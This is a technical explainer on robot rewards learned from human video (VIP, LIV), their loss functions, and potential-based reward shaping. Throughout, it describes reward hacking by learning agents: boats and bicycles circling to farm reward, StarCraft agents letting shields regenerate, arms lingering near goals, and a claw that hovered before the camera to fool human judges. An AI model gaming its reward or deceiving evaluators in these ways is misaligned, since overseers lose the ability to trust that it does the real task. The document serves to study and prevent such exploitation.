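# Robot rewards from human video as differences in distance to a goal: what potential-based shaping guarantees and where it is exploited

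## Goal images, learned rewards and exploitation

In reward learning from human video, researchers train a neural network on recordings of people handling ordinary objects until it can estimate how far a camera image is from a picture of the finished task. A robot then practises by trial and error, and at every step a program rewards it for reducing the estimated distance. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) introduced a system of this kind, called VIP, in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. LIV, which also accepts a goal in words, followed in 2023.

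VIP and LIV both compute the reward as the difference between two successive estimates. Papers on such rewards often cite a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Under the theorem's conditions, adding a reward of a closely related form to the reward that defines a task leaves the best way of doing the task unchanged. The theorem may offer VIP and LIV some protection against a robot that collects reward without doing its job, but how much depends on details that take some vocabulary to explain.

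A robot arm might have to lift a small cube off a table when its only instruction is a photograph of the finished state, with the gripper holding the cube well above the table. In *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024) used lifting tasks like this, in simulation and on a real arm, to test rewards learned from video.

### States, rewards and values

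Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, here the arm and its control program, improves by trial and error. The *state* is the situation at one moment: the joint angles, the opening of the gripper and the position of the cube. An *action* is the command for the next fraction of a second, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left or closing its fingers. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training changes that rule. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to success or a time limit. A robot that works from a camera has only an image of the state, which can leave out something that matters, such as the position of the cube when the gripper hides it.

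After each action the agent receives one number, the *reward*. The *task reward* is the one that defines the job, and for the cube it is 1 when the cube is up and 0 otherwise. Since it is zero nearly all the time, researchers also call it the sparse reward. What the agent tries to maximize is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

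Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. It keeps the sum finite if the robot never stops, and it makes a reward count for more the sooner the robot earns it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there on. If the episode ends with a reward of 1 when the cube is up, a state 15 steps before certain success has value 0.86, and a state from which the arm will never lift the cube has value 0. A correct value function therefore measures progress. A *goal-conditioned* value function takes a goal as a second input, so the same image of the table can get different values depending on whether the goal is a photograph of the lifted cube or of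 the cube in a bowl. Schaul and colleagues proposed a neural network of this type in 2015, according to *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021).

### Why success alone teaches slowly

The task reward is given for the right outcome, but an untrained arm almost never receives it. To lift the cube by chance, the arm has to reach the right spot with its fingers open, close them at the right moment and then move up. Suppose random movement does this once in 5,000 attempts, and each attempt takes twenty seconds including the reset. The first reward then arrives after about 28 hours on average. Until then, every episode has a return of zero, so the learning algorithm cannot rank an attempt that nudged the cube above one that pointed the gripper at the ceiling.

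Those figures are invented, but the problem occurs in real experiments. Biza and colleagues found that training on physical robots failed with the sparse reward alone but succeeded in one to two hours when they added a learned reward. In the simulated kitchen that Ma and colleagues used, a policy trained with the sparse reward made no progress even when it received the true state instead of camera images. This suggests that the obstacle there was the reward rather than perception.

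Sparse reward can work, but usually alongside some other source of guidance. *RARM* (2026) lists three workarounds: training in simulation and transferring the result, collecting data on real robots at massive scale, and using demonstrations and human interventions to reduce blind search. Success-only rewards remain common on real robots, according to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), although they need many samples.

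### What a hand-written reward costs

The older remedy is a *dense* reward, which changes at nearly every step, so the algorithm can tell whether the arm is making progress. robosuite, a toolkit for robot simulation, includes a cube-lifting task with both sparse and dense rewards. The sparse version gives 2.25 when the cube is lifted. The dense version is the sum of three parts: between 0 and 1 for bringing the gripper towards the cube, 0.25 for grasping it, and 1 for lifting it. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for another simulator, includes code that calculates the approach reward as 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance between gripper and cube. With d in metres, this gives about 0.24 at ten centimetres and 0.90 at one centimetre, so the reward rises from the first movement towards the cube.

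The distance d is hard to measure outside a simulator. A simulated robot's program can look up the cube's exact position, but on a real table that position has to be measured. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, pointed out that the engineer must then either fit the workspace with extra sensors or build a separate perception system, which learning from camera images should make unnecessary. A year later, *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described many of these solutions as "manual and tedious". Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, still report that a good dense reward usually requires information available only in a simulator.

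Each task also needs its own hand-written reward, since one for lifting a cube doesn't work for opening a drawer. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that hand-written rewards are brittle even within one task when the object, position or camera angle changes.

The relative sizes of the rewards, such as a grasp being worth a quarter of a lift, are also guesses, and a bad guess changes what the robot learns. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that a distance-based reward can create artificial local optima, states from which every small change lowers the reward although a much better state exists further away. An arm that presses its closed fingers against the side of the cube may be in one. It already has almost all of the reward for approaching, and it would have to back away before it could get a proper grip.

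### From two images to a distance

It is much easier to specify a goal with a photograph of the finished state than with a formula. To turn the photograph into a reward, a program has to measure how far the current image is from it. Comparing the two pixel by pixel works badly because a moved lamp changes thousands of pixels, while the cube covers only a few.

Researchers therefore compare *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a trained network turns images or sentences. Training gives similar lists to images that belong together by whatever standard the training applied. The *goal distance* is the straight-line distance between the embedding of the current image and the embedding of the goal.

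Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the photograph of the lifted cube has the embedding (0.9, 0.4) and the current image has (0.3, −0.4). The coordinates differ by 0.6 and 0.8, so the goal distance is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0. After the arm moves, the new image has the embedding (0.6, 0.0), so the differences are 0.3 and 0.4 and the distance is 0.5. Let S be the negative of the goal distance, so that a higher number is better. S has risen from −1.0 to −0.5, and a program that rewards the change in S gives the arm 0.5 for that step. If the goal is a sentence, the same method works with a network that embeds words and images together, often with the angle between the two embeddings as the measure.

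The reward now depends on how the network measures closeness. Ma and colleagues found that distances in the embeddings of networks trained for other purposes, such as recognizing objects, did not make effective rewards. Methods that learn from video mostly train the network, as *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) explains, so that the distance between an image and a goal reflects the number of video frames between them. A hand about to lift a cup is a few frames from the end of the clip, while a hand still reaching across the table is many frames away. With this training, S estimates a goal-conditioned value without anyone having to locate the cup.

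### What human video offers and what it lacks

Robot recordings are scarce and expensive to make, whereas video of people is easier to get. VIP was trained on Ego4D, a collection of first-person video from around the world (3,000 hours, according to its title). Most of the people in it are trying to get something done, which makes the video attractive for learning what progress toward a goal looks like.

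Human video contains no actions. A clip shows a hand closing on a cup, but it doesn't record the muscle commands, or the motor commands that would make a robot do the same, so a policy cannot simply copy them. A value function can still be learned from video because it takes only states as input.

The human video contains no robots. The network learns its distances from images of five-fingered hands, but the robot arm has a two-fingered gripper. Experiments are needed to show whether the distances carry over to the robot.

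For learning a reward, the most awkward gap in human video is the lack of failures. People mostly succeed at picking up cups, and hardly anyone films a hand that closes on the air beside the cup and then rises as though it held something. Krack and colleagues observe that a reward model built from successful demonstrations is meaningful only in the states those demonstrations cover, and that a robot learning from scratch spends its early training in other states. They also object, with VIP and LIV among their examples, that visual similarity does not always mean progress.

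### Three ways to score without lifting the cube

*Exploitation*, or reward hacking, means scoring high on the learned reward without doing the task. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines reward hacking more strictly, as a change of policy that raises the expected return under the reward used in training but lowers it under the reward the designer intended.

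That definition is precise, but it leaves out too much for the cube. An untrained arm's intended return is about zero, so it cannot fall any lower when the arm learns to exploit the reward, and it can even rise. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet with Robometer, a reward model that scores camera frames against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose and those failures did not. The broader definition is therefore more useful for robots that are still learning.

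On the cube task, exploitation can take three forms, and they have different causes.

*Circling* means collecting reward by going round a loop. If the program rewards the arm for every centimetre it moves towards the cube and doesn't penalise it for moving away, the arm can collect reward indefinitely by swinging back and forth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It steered the boat in circles through a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, never finished the race, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The paper also describes agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that were rewarded for damage and let enemy shields recover to damage them again.

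A *false goal* is a state that the embedding places close to the goal although the task is not done. For example, the arm may copy the pose in the goal photograph, gripper closed and raised, while the cube stays on the table. The two images are nearly alike because the arm fills much of the picture and the cube very little, and the empty-handed pose is far easier to reach than the real goal. Biza and colleagues show a network trained with VIP's method giving such a state a high value. Human judges can also be fooled, as Dharna and colleagues found with a simulated claw that was rewarded by people watching on a screen. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to have grasped the object.

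*Lingering* means staying near the goal without finishing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an arm that hovers close to the target region instead of putting the object down. This can happen when hovering yields a higher return than finishing. Suppose the reward at each step of a lifting task is closeness to the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the episode ends when the cube is up. With γ = 0.99, an arm that hovers at 0.9 forever receives a return of 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90, while an arm that completes the lift receives 1 and then nothing. robosuite's cube task avoids this problem by running each episode for a fixed number of steps (1,000 by default), so the arm keeps receiving reward while the cube is lifted.

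S may be perfectly accurate when the arm circles or lingers. The arm does approach the cube on each swing, and it is close to the goal while it hovers. The problem is how the rewards add up over time. With a false goal, S itself is wrong. VIP and LIV reward the arm at each step with S(next image) − S(current image), the *plain difference*. Which of the three failures does this form rule out, and under what conditions?

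## How VIP and LIV learn a distance to the goal

The reward is a difference between two estimates of S, so it is only as accurate as those estimates. VIP trains a network to estimate S from video clips without task labels, progress annotations or recorded actions. The only information about progress in these clips is the order of the frames.

VIP uses that order by starting from a reinforcement-learning problem that nobody can solve directly. Regression would be more obvious and simpler, since it would only train the network to predict how many frames lie between two frames of a clip. But VIP's approach determines how S changes from one step to the next, and therefore the robot's reward.

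### A goal-reaching problem without actions

Ma and colleagues treat the people in the videos as the agents. The last frame of a clip serves as the person's goal, and the task is to find the best policy for reaching it from recordings alone. Researchers call this *offline* reinforcement learning, since the learner cannot try anything out. The reward is −1 for every frame that is not the goal and 0 at the goal, so the return is higher the sooner the person gets there. The objective is

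E[Σ γᵗ r(oₜ; g)] − KL(what the policy does ‖ what the people did)

where E stands for an average, oₜ is the image at step t and g is the goal image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It keeps the policy close to behaviour that occurs in the data.

A program cannot search for this policy, because the videos contain no actions and it isn't even clear what the set of human actions should be. However, many optimization problems have a *dual*, a second problem with different unknowns and the same solution value. To reach it, Ma and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each combination of image and action. These frequencies have to balance, since a person can only leave a state as often as they enter it. The dual has one unknown for each state, V, which works like a price on that balancing condition and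 plays the part of a value function. The dual problem is to choose V so as to minimize

(1 − γ) · E[V(first frame)] + log E[exp(r + γV(next frame) − V(current frame))]

The average on the left is over the opening frames of clips, and the one inside the logarithm is over pairs of consecutive frames. Actions no longer appear because they matter only through the image they lead to, and the next frame of the video already shows that image if the same action in the same state always has the same result. The proof requires such deterministic dynamics, an assumption that is only roughly true when a hand rummages in a full drawer.

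### From the dual problem to the loss

Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the *loss*. Two more steps turn the dual into VIP's loss, and each changes what the network learns.

Ma and colleagues do not train a separate network for V. They set V equal to S, the negative goal distance. The full dual also has an outer problem, which is to choose the embedding that makes the minimum over V as large as possible. They assume that the inner minimum has been found and train only the embedding, which reverses the sign of the whole expression:

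(1 − γ) · E[−S(first)] − log E[exp(x)], with x = −1 + γS(next) − S(current)

The number x is negative when the current frame has a higher value than the next frame justifies.

Next, they move the minus sign from in front of the logarithm into the exponent. By Jensen's inequality, −log E[exp(x)] is never larger than log E[exp(−x)], so the new loss is an upper bound on the old one. Ma and colleagues chose it for numerical stability, but it also changes which frames count most. Take two pairs of frames, one with x = 2 and one with x = −2. The old expression comes to about −1.3, so the pair that satisfies the condition hides the pair that violates it. The new expression comes to about +1.3 because the violation dominates. Written with the goal distance d = −S, the final loss is

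loss = (1 − γ) · E[d(first)] + log E[exp(1 + γd(next) − d(current))]

The main equation in the VIP paper has the signs of the two distances inside the exponential reversed. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *TimeRewarder* that this contradicts VIP's pseudocode and released code, which use the form above.

The part before the plus sign pulls the first frame of a clip towards the last. The part after it penalizes any frame whose value exceeds −1 plus the discounted value of the next frame. This means a frame's distance to the goal should be at least γ times the next frame's distance, plus 1. If the next frame is at distance 10 and γ is 0.98, the current frame should be at 10.8 or more. At 10.3 it contributes exp(0.5), or about 1.65, to the average, and at 12 only about 0.30.

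This step penalty requires the frame just before the goal to be at least 1 away from it, the frame before that at least 1.98, and so on backwards through the clip. Frames long before the goal therefore end up far from it in the embedding, although the penalty only compares each frame's distance with the next frame's. Ordinary time-contrastive learning pulls together frames that are close in time and explicitly pushes apart those that are far apart in time. Ma and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 demonstrations of a simulated robot opening a sliding cabinet door, using two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot them. The ordinary method's distance curve had many local minima, while VIP's fell smoothly.

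Pulling the first and last frames together seems to matter too. When Ma and colleagues trained a network on the squared error of the step condition alone, its rewards were competitive on tasks that began near the object but fell far behind VIP's on tasks that began further away.

Reversing the sign changes which continuation sets a frame's value when similar frames in different clips continue differently. The original dual pushes the value up to at least −1 plus the discounted value of the next frame, so the quickest continuation sets it. The VIP loss pushes the value down to at most that amount, so the slowest continuation sets it, and VIP's distance should lean towards the slower ways of finishing. Within a single clip, each frame has one successor, so the two conditions agree when they hold with equality.

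Ma and colleagues trained the network on about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, each 10 to 150 frames long, for a total of 4.3 million frames. The network, a standard image-recognition design called ResNet50, turns each image into 1,024 numbers. The discount factor γ is 0.98. At each training step, the program picks a random stretch of a clip and treats its first and last frames as the start and the goal. A 100-frame clip therefore has 4,950 possible pairs of start and goal, many of which end in the middle of a movement.

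The program also adds three pairs of consecutive frames from other videos to each stretch's step penalty. Those frames are unrelated to the goal, and a person in them never reaches it. If the distance stays the same from frame to frame, the step condition becomes d ≥ 1 + 0.98d, which holds only when d is at least 50.

### The ideal distance

Suppose the step condition holds exactly, so that d(current) = 1 + γd(next), and the distance at the goal is 0. Then a frame K steps before the goal has the distance

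d(K) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(K−1) = (1 − γ^K) / (1 − γ)

This sum counts the remaining steps, with less weight on later ones. Liu and colleagues give the same sum, but the one printed in the VIP paper has an extra term, which would put the goal at distance 1 from itself.

The plain difference for one step towards the goal is d(K) − d(K−1). All the terms cancel except the last, so the step pays γ^(K−1). With γ = 0.98 the numbers are:

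| Steps to the goal (K) | Ideal distance | Reward for the next step towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 19.8 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 31.8 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 0.14 |

The distance flattens as K grows and never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 50. Early progress in a long task therefore receives much less reward than the final steps, even though S is exactly right throughout. Plain regression on the number of frames would give every step towards the goal the same reward.

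Training may not reach this ideal, because the loss does not fix the scale of the distances. Liu and colleagues prove this by multiplying every ideal distance on a chain of N steps by a constant c. The pull term is then c(1 − γ^N) and the step penalty is 1 − c, so the loss is 1 − cγ^N, which falls without limit as c grows. On a 50-step clip, each increase of c by 1 lowers the loss by about 0.36. The VIP loss therefore has no minimum, and the ideal in the table, where c = 1, does not minimize it.

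Training eventually stops, and VIP's includes a small penalty on the network's weights, so c stays finite in practice. When training worked, Liu and colleagues found that the learned distance looked roughly like the ideal distance multiplied by a constant. The rewards may then keep the shape shown in the table, with a step earning cγ^(K−1), but their size has to be measured on the trained network because the formula doesn't determine it.

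### What the proof leaves open

Ma and colleagues prove that the distance to the goal falls at every step of an optimal path if the dynamics are deterministic and the embedding's distances equal the ideal ones. From a state K steps away, an optimal policy moves to a state K − 1 steps away. The sum for K − 1 steps has one fewer positive term, so the distance is smaller.

The argument is sound, but its main assumption is what training has to achieve. It also covers only the steps that the best policy takes. A robot also needs the converse, that a falling distance means progress. The converse would hold if S were exact in every state, because a smaller distance would then always mean fewer steps to the goal. But training constrains S only on images that resemble the clips, which rarely show failed attempts, and the unrelated frames from other videos add little information about such failures.

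Liu and colleagues looked at failed attempts after training VIP on 100 videos of a simulated robot doing each task, so the gap between human and robot images played no part. In one failed attempt to open a window, the arm made the opening movement in mid-air without touching the handle, which looked similar enough to a successful attempt to mislead VIP's estimate. In a different task, the arm grasped a basketball but never lifted it, and VIP's estimate did not reflect this partial progress. Both examples were picked for illustration, so they show that these errors occur but not how often.

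A network that receives only one image at a time can also be unable to learn the ideal distance. Liu and colleagues describe a hand that reaches for a drawer, opens it, puts something inside and withdraws. The same image may occur four steps before the end and again one step before it. The network has to give both moments the same distance, perhaps 2.5, which is wrong for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several recent frames, which would distinguish the two moments.

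Learning from human video also assumes that people in the clips head fairly directly for what the last frame shows. In *VLD*, Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025) trained a network for robot navigation to predict the number of steps to a goal image. When trained only on real-world video, most of it filmed by people walking through cities, the network predicted nearly the same distance for everything. Adding simulated routes that went straight to a goal solved the problem. They attribute the failure to the aimlessness of the walking videos. Household chores are more purposeful than these walks, but a random stretch of Ego4D can still contain a lot of looking around.

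Milikic and colleagues also measured how well VIP's distances to the last frame put a sequence's frames in order. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect order, 0 for random order and −1 for reversed order. On simulated indoor routes of up to 20 steps, the released VIP network scored 0.29, and a version retrained on navigation data scored 0.55. Navigation is hard for a network built for manipulation because the goal is often out of sight.

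Comparing losses within one network design shows the effect of the loss itself more clearly. At 20 steps, the VIP loss scored 0.73, about the same as regression with squared error at 0.71. At 100 steps, the VIP loss scored 0.43 and regression scored 0.61. This may be partly because the ideal distance flattens far from the goal, where neighbouring frames differ by only 0.14 and a small error can swap their order.

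### Smoothness on recorded videos

For manipulation, the most direct evidence comes from VIP's own measurements. Ma and colleagues took 50-frame recordings of a real robot arm doing tabletop tasks and counted the steps at which the distance to the last frame went up. At these steps, which they call "bumps", the plain difference is negative. VIP had bumps at 24 percent of the steps, and R3M, a network trained on the same Ego4D clips with time-contrastive learning and text descriptions, had them at 32 percent. Three networks with no special training for robots or video had more bumps: 37 percent for a ResNet50 trained to classify photographs, 38 percent for MoCo, trained on photographs without labels, and 44 percent for CLIP, trained to match images with captions. A distance that went up and down at random would have about 50 percent.

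VIP transfers to robot images well enough to be useful. Ideally, no step on an optimal path would earn a negative reward, but about 12 of the 49 steps in an average recording do. Some of these negative rewards may be correct, because a person guiding an arm through a task does not take the best possible action at every moment.

VIP also had the fewest bumps on Ego4D, but it had more there than on the robot recordings. This difference makes sense because the robot videos are visually simpler and each shows one task, while a 50-frame excerpt from Ego4D may stop halfway through an activity.

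The size of the bumps matters as well as their number, because one large spurious reward can outweigh many small correct ones. So Ma and colleagues put the networks on a common scale and plotted a histogram of the plain differences on the robot recordings. A tall peak just above zero would be best, because it means steady progress in small amounts. VIP had about 20 percent more steps than R3M in the lowest positive bin. It also had fewer negative rewards and almost none of the extreme rewards, positive or negative, that R3M produced.

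However, a smooth rise in S on these recordings is only weak evidence that S will work as a reward for trial-and-error learning. The recordings show how S behaves while someone guides the arm through the task, and S can rise just as smoothly on the way to a false goal.

### LIV: goals in words

VIP needs a photograph of the finished task, which can be awkward to supply if the robot has never done it. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the user write an instruction such as "open the microwave" instead. A second network turns the sentence into an embedding of the same length as an image's, so S can compare the two.

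The simplest way to extend VIP to language goals is to apply its loss twice, once with the clip's last frame as the goal and once with the clip's written description. This does not obviously place the two goals close together in the embedding. A photograph of an open microwave and a description of it could be far apart, and the robot would then receive different rewards for the same task depending on which was used as the goal.

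LIV deals with this through a contrastive loss, the type of loss used to train CLIP. It is computed on a batch of last frames and their descriptions, and is small when each description has a high similarity to its own frame and a low similarity to the frames of other clips. Ma and colleagues show that the VIP loss for language goals equals this contrastive loss plus a constant when the video is degenerate and repeats a single frame. The current and next frames are then identical, so the exponent in the VIP loss becomes 1 + (1 − γ)S.

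The final LIV loss is the VIP loss for image goals plus this contrastive loss, with equal weight. The initial training on human video also used the VIP loss for language goals because it gave better models in preliminary tests.

LIV also uses a different similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A reward of −1 at every step can produce values between −1/(1 − γ) and 0, so LIV divides the cosine by 1 − γ to cover that range. With γ = 0.98, this multiplies the cosine by 50.

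S can no longer grow without limit, which removes the problem that Liu and colleagues found in the VIP loss. However, the scaled cosine runs from −50 to 50, and an image compared with itself always scores 50, although the value at the goal should be 0. If the step condition held exactly from there, S would be −50 + 100γ^K at K steps from an image goal. The reward from the plain difference would then be 2γ^(K−1) per step, twice VIP's ideal reward at every distance.

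Ma and colleagues trained LIV on EPIC-KITCHENS, a collection of first-person video of people working in their kitchens. The dataset has 90,000 segments with 20 million frames and 20,000 different written descriptions. Training started from CLIP's weights, so the network could already match images with words.

On videos not used in training, the distance to the goal usually falls as the task proceeds, including in some videos of robots. In one, a robot puts a hat on a bottle, and both the image curve and the language curve have a bump where it lifts the hat higher than necessary. In other videos, a robot does something and then undoes it, such as opening and then closing a fridge. With the last frame as the image goal and the earlier action as the language goal, the two curves run in opposite directions, as they should. Ma and colleagues also show videos in which the language curve doesn't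 follow the task, and they suspect that differences in viewpoint, robot body and wording are the cause.

The curves are consistently less smooth for language goals than for image goals. An image goal taken from the same video shares its kitchen, camera angle and lighting with every other frame, but with a language goal the network must match a word like "microwave" to an object in an unfamiliar scene. Ma and colleagues call this the language grounding gap. The contrastive loss probably doesn't help much with the middle of a task, since it only matches a description with the last frame.

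The gap was large in the real-robot toy kitchen. LIV's image curves were reasonable there without further training, but its language curves were unusable. Training on recordings from the same robot made both smoother. In a simulated kitchen, additional training with the contrastive loss alone matched the last frames to their descriptions almost perfectly. However, the curves for earlier frames, which a reward computed at every step depends on, became uneven and varied widely.

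### Doing and undoing

Straight-line distance and cosine similarity are the same from A to B as from B to A, but many household tasks are not symmetric. Suppose a clip shows a hand sweeping a cube off a table in five frames. The ideal distance from the cube on the table to the cube on the floor is 4.8. Because the network's distance is symmetric, it will also be 4.8 from the floor back to the table. For an arm bolted to the table that cannot reach the floor, the correct distance back is 50. If the goal photograph shows the cube on the table, the robot's penalty for knocking it off is 4.8 when it should be 50.

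Ma and colleagues list this among VIP's limitations, though they did not notice any harm in practice. That may be because the robot could undo its actions in their tasks, for example by reopening a drawer or pushing a bottle back. They suggest replacing the distance with a *quasimetric*, which can differ between the two directions but still obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to C is never longer than going from A to B and then from B to C. The minimum number of steps from one state to another has these properties.

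A quasimetric isn't hard to build. *Rectified linear units*, a common component of neural networks, keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a program subtracts the end point's coordinates from the starting point's and adds up only the positive differences, the distance from (3, 1) to (1, 2) is 2 and the distance back is 1. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) uses rectified linear units for a simple quasimetric and reviews two more elaborate ones, the Wide Norm and the Interval Quasimetric Embedding.

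Training such a distance from video is harder. The best-known method, quasimetric reinforcement learning, pushes random pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping consecutive states at most one step apart. By the triangle inequality, no distance can then exceed the length of the shortest recorded route, and pushing the states apart raises the distance to that length. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the learned distance as an undiscounted count of steps. With such a distance, the plain difference would give a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal, near or far, which would remove both the flattening and the symmetry.

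Milikic and colleagues tried this quasimetric loss on their navigation data. On the simulated routes of up to 20 steps, it scored 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the VIP loss. In a second set of buildings, the scores were 0.06 and 0.79. Training was unstable, and the model tended to underestimate long distances. The low scores may come from optimization problems rather than from asymmetry, because their own best model also treats the current image and the goal differently and scored 0.82.

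Other recent quasimetric work offers little guidance on learning from human video. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns from data that include recorded actions, which human video lacks. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) says such multistep methods get better results over long horizons but can perform worse when the assumed structure does not fit the problem.

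TimeRewarder predicts a signed distance instead. Liu and colleagues train it on pairs of frames in both orders, with a positive target if the second frame comes later in the clip and a negative one if it comes earlier. It then rewards the robot with the predicted distance from each frame to the next, without a goal image. Undoing progress therefore directly reduces the robot's reward. But the targets for doing and undoing a step have the same size, so the robot still loses no more reward for the fallen cube than for a cube it could easily put back.

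*ViVa* (Dashora, Ghosh and Levine, 2025) describes the method most similar to VIP that doesn't use a symmetric distance. It also trains on Ego4D with a reward of −1 per step, but its network takes the current image and the goal as inputs and outputs the value directly, so the value can change when the two images are swapped. Its loss also puts more weight on steps that approach the goal, so quick routes influence the value more than slow ones, whereas VIP's loss tends to do the opposite.

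After training on Ego4D, ViVa needed further training on video from the robot's own environment. Dashora and colleagues changed the loss, the network and the training data at once, so their experiments cannot show how much of the difference from VIP is due to asymmetry.

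## What potential-based shaping guarantees

A distance learned from video will be wrong in some states, so a reward computed from it may be wrong too. Under Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem, however, adding even a worthless estimate to a task reward does not change which policy is best, as long as it is added in the right form.

### The theorem and two proofs

The theorem concerns a *Markov decision process*: a finite set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a discount factor γ and a task reward R. A designer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function that gives each state one number, and adds a shaping reward to R at every step:

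F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. Klassen (2016) states in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, that a policy is optimal under R + F if and only if it is optimal under R. When γ is 1, the theorem also requires an end state that every policy eventually reaches, so it does not cover an arm that can wait forever.

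The shorter proof adds up the shaping rewards along one attempt, which passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after Φ(s₀) appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. Both terms carry the same power of γ, so they cancel, making this a telescoping sum. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) uses this to show that the return with shaping is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent's actions cannot change its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

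Klassen's slides give the other proof, which uses *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and the best that can follow it:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

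Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

With Q′ = Q − Φ, this is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, so Q′ gives the optimal Q-values of the shaped task. Suppose closing the gripper has a Q-value of 0.8, raising it has 0.5, and the potential of the current state is 0.6. The shaped values are 0.2 and −0.1, and closing the gripper is still better by 0.3. The Q-values of any other policy shift in the same way, so a policy that falls short of the optimum in the shaped task falls short by the same amount in the original one.

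### Why circling earns nothing

Suppose an arm has a potential of −5 at position A and −4 at position B, which is closer to the cube, and γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, and moving back gives 0.9 × (−5) + 4 = −0.5. The discounted total for the round trip is 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The arm would get the same total by waiting at A for two steps, since each step there gives 0.5 before discounting. In general, a loop of L steps that starts and ends at state s gives a discounted total of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), exactly what the agent would get by waiting at s for L steps.

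Wiewiora (2003) states in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping. With negative potentials, such as S, this holds only relative to waiting.

A bonus that pays for progress but charges nothing for retreat has no such balance. For the same two positions, the returns over an endless attempt are:

| Behaviour, starting at A | Discounted difference | Bonus for progress only |
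|---|---|---|
| Wait at A | 5 | 0 |
| Move to B and stay there | 5 | 1 |
| Swing between A and B | 5 | 5.3 |

The classic case is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm report that in early experiments the agent earned a reward for heading towards the goal and lost nothing for heading the other way, so it kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

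Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of four positions in front of a goal that gives a reward of 100. Each move gives −1, and a bonus of 3 is added for each move toward the goal. Moving one position forward and back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, the agent can collect more than 100 by repeating this. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per position, the backward move gives −4 and the round trip totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

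Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested such a bonus in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the only opening in a wall or a line of lava, seeing only the squares in front of it. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns. If the bonus is for progress only, an agent that repeats this until time runs out can collect about 2.0, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents they trained with the bonus learned the task.

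Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, found a less obvious loop in image navigation, where a simulated agent must find where a photograph was taken. An earlier reward function rewarded the agent for turning towards the goal, but only within a set radius of it. Their agent learned never to end the episode. It entered the radius, turned to face the goal, left, turned back and entered again. Because turning outside the radius carried no penalty, the agent could collect the same reward on every visit. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed this loop because it appears only when training at sufficient scale.

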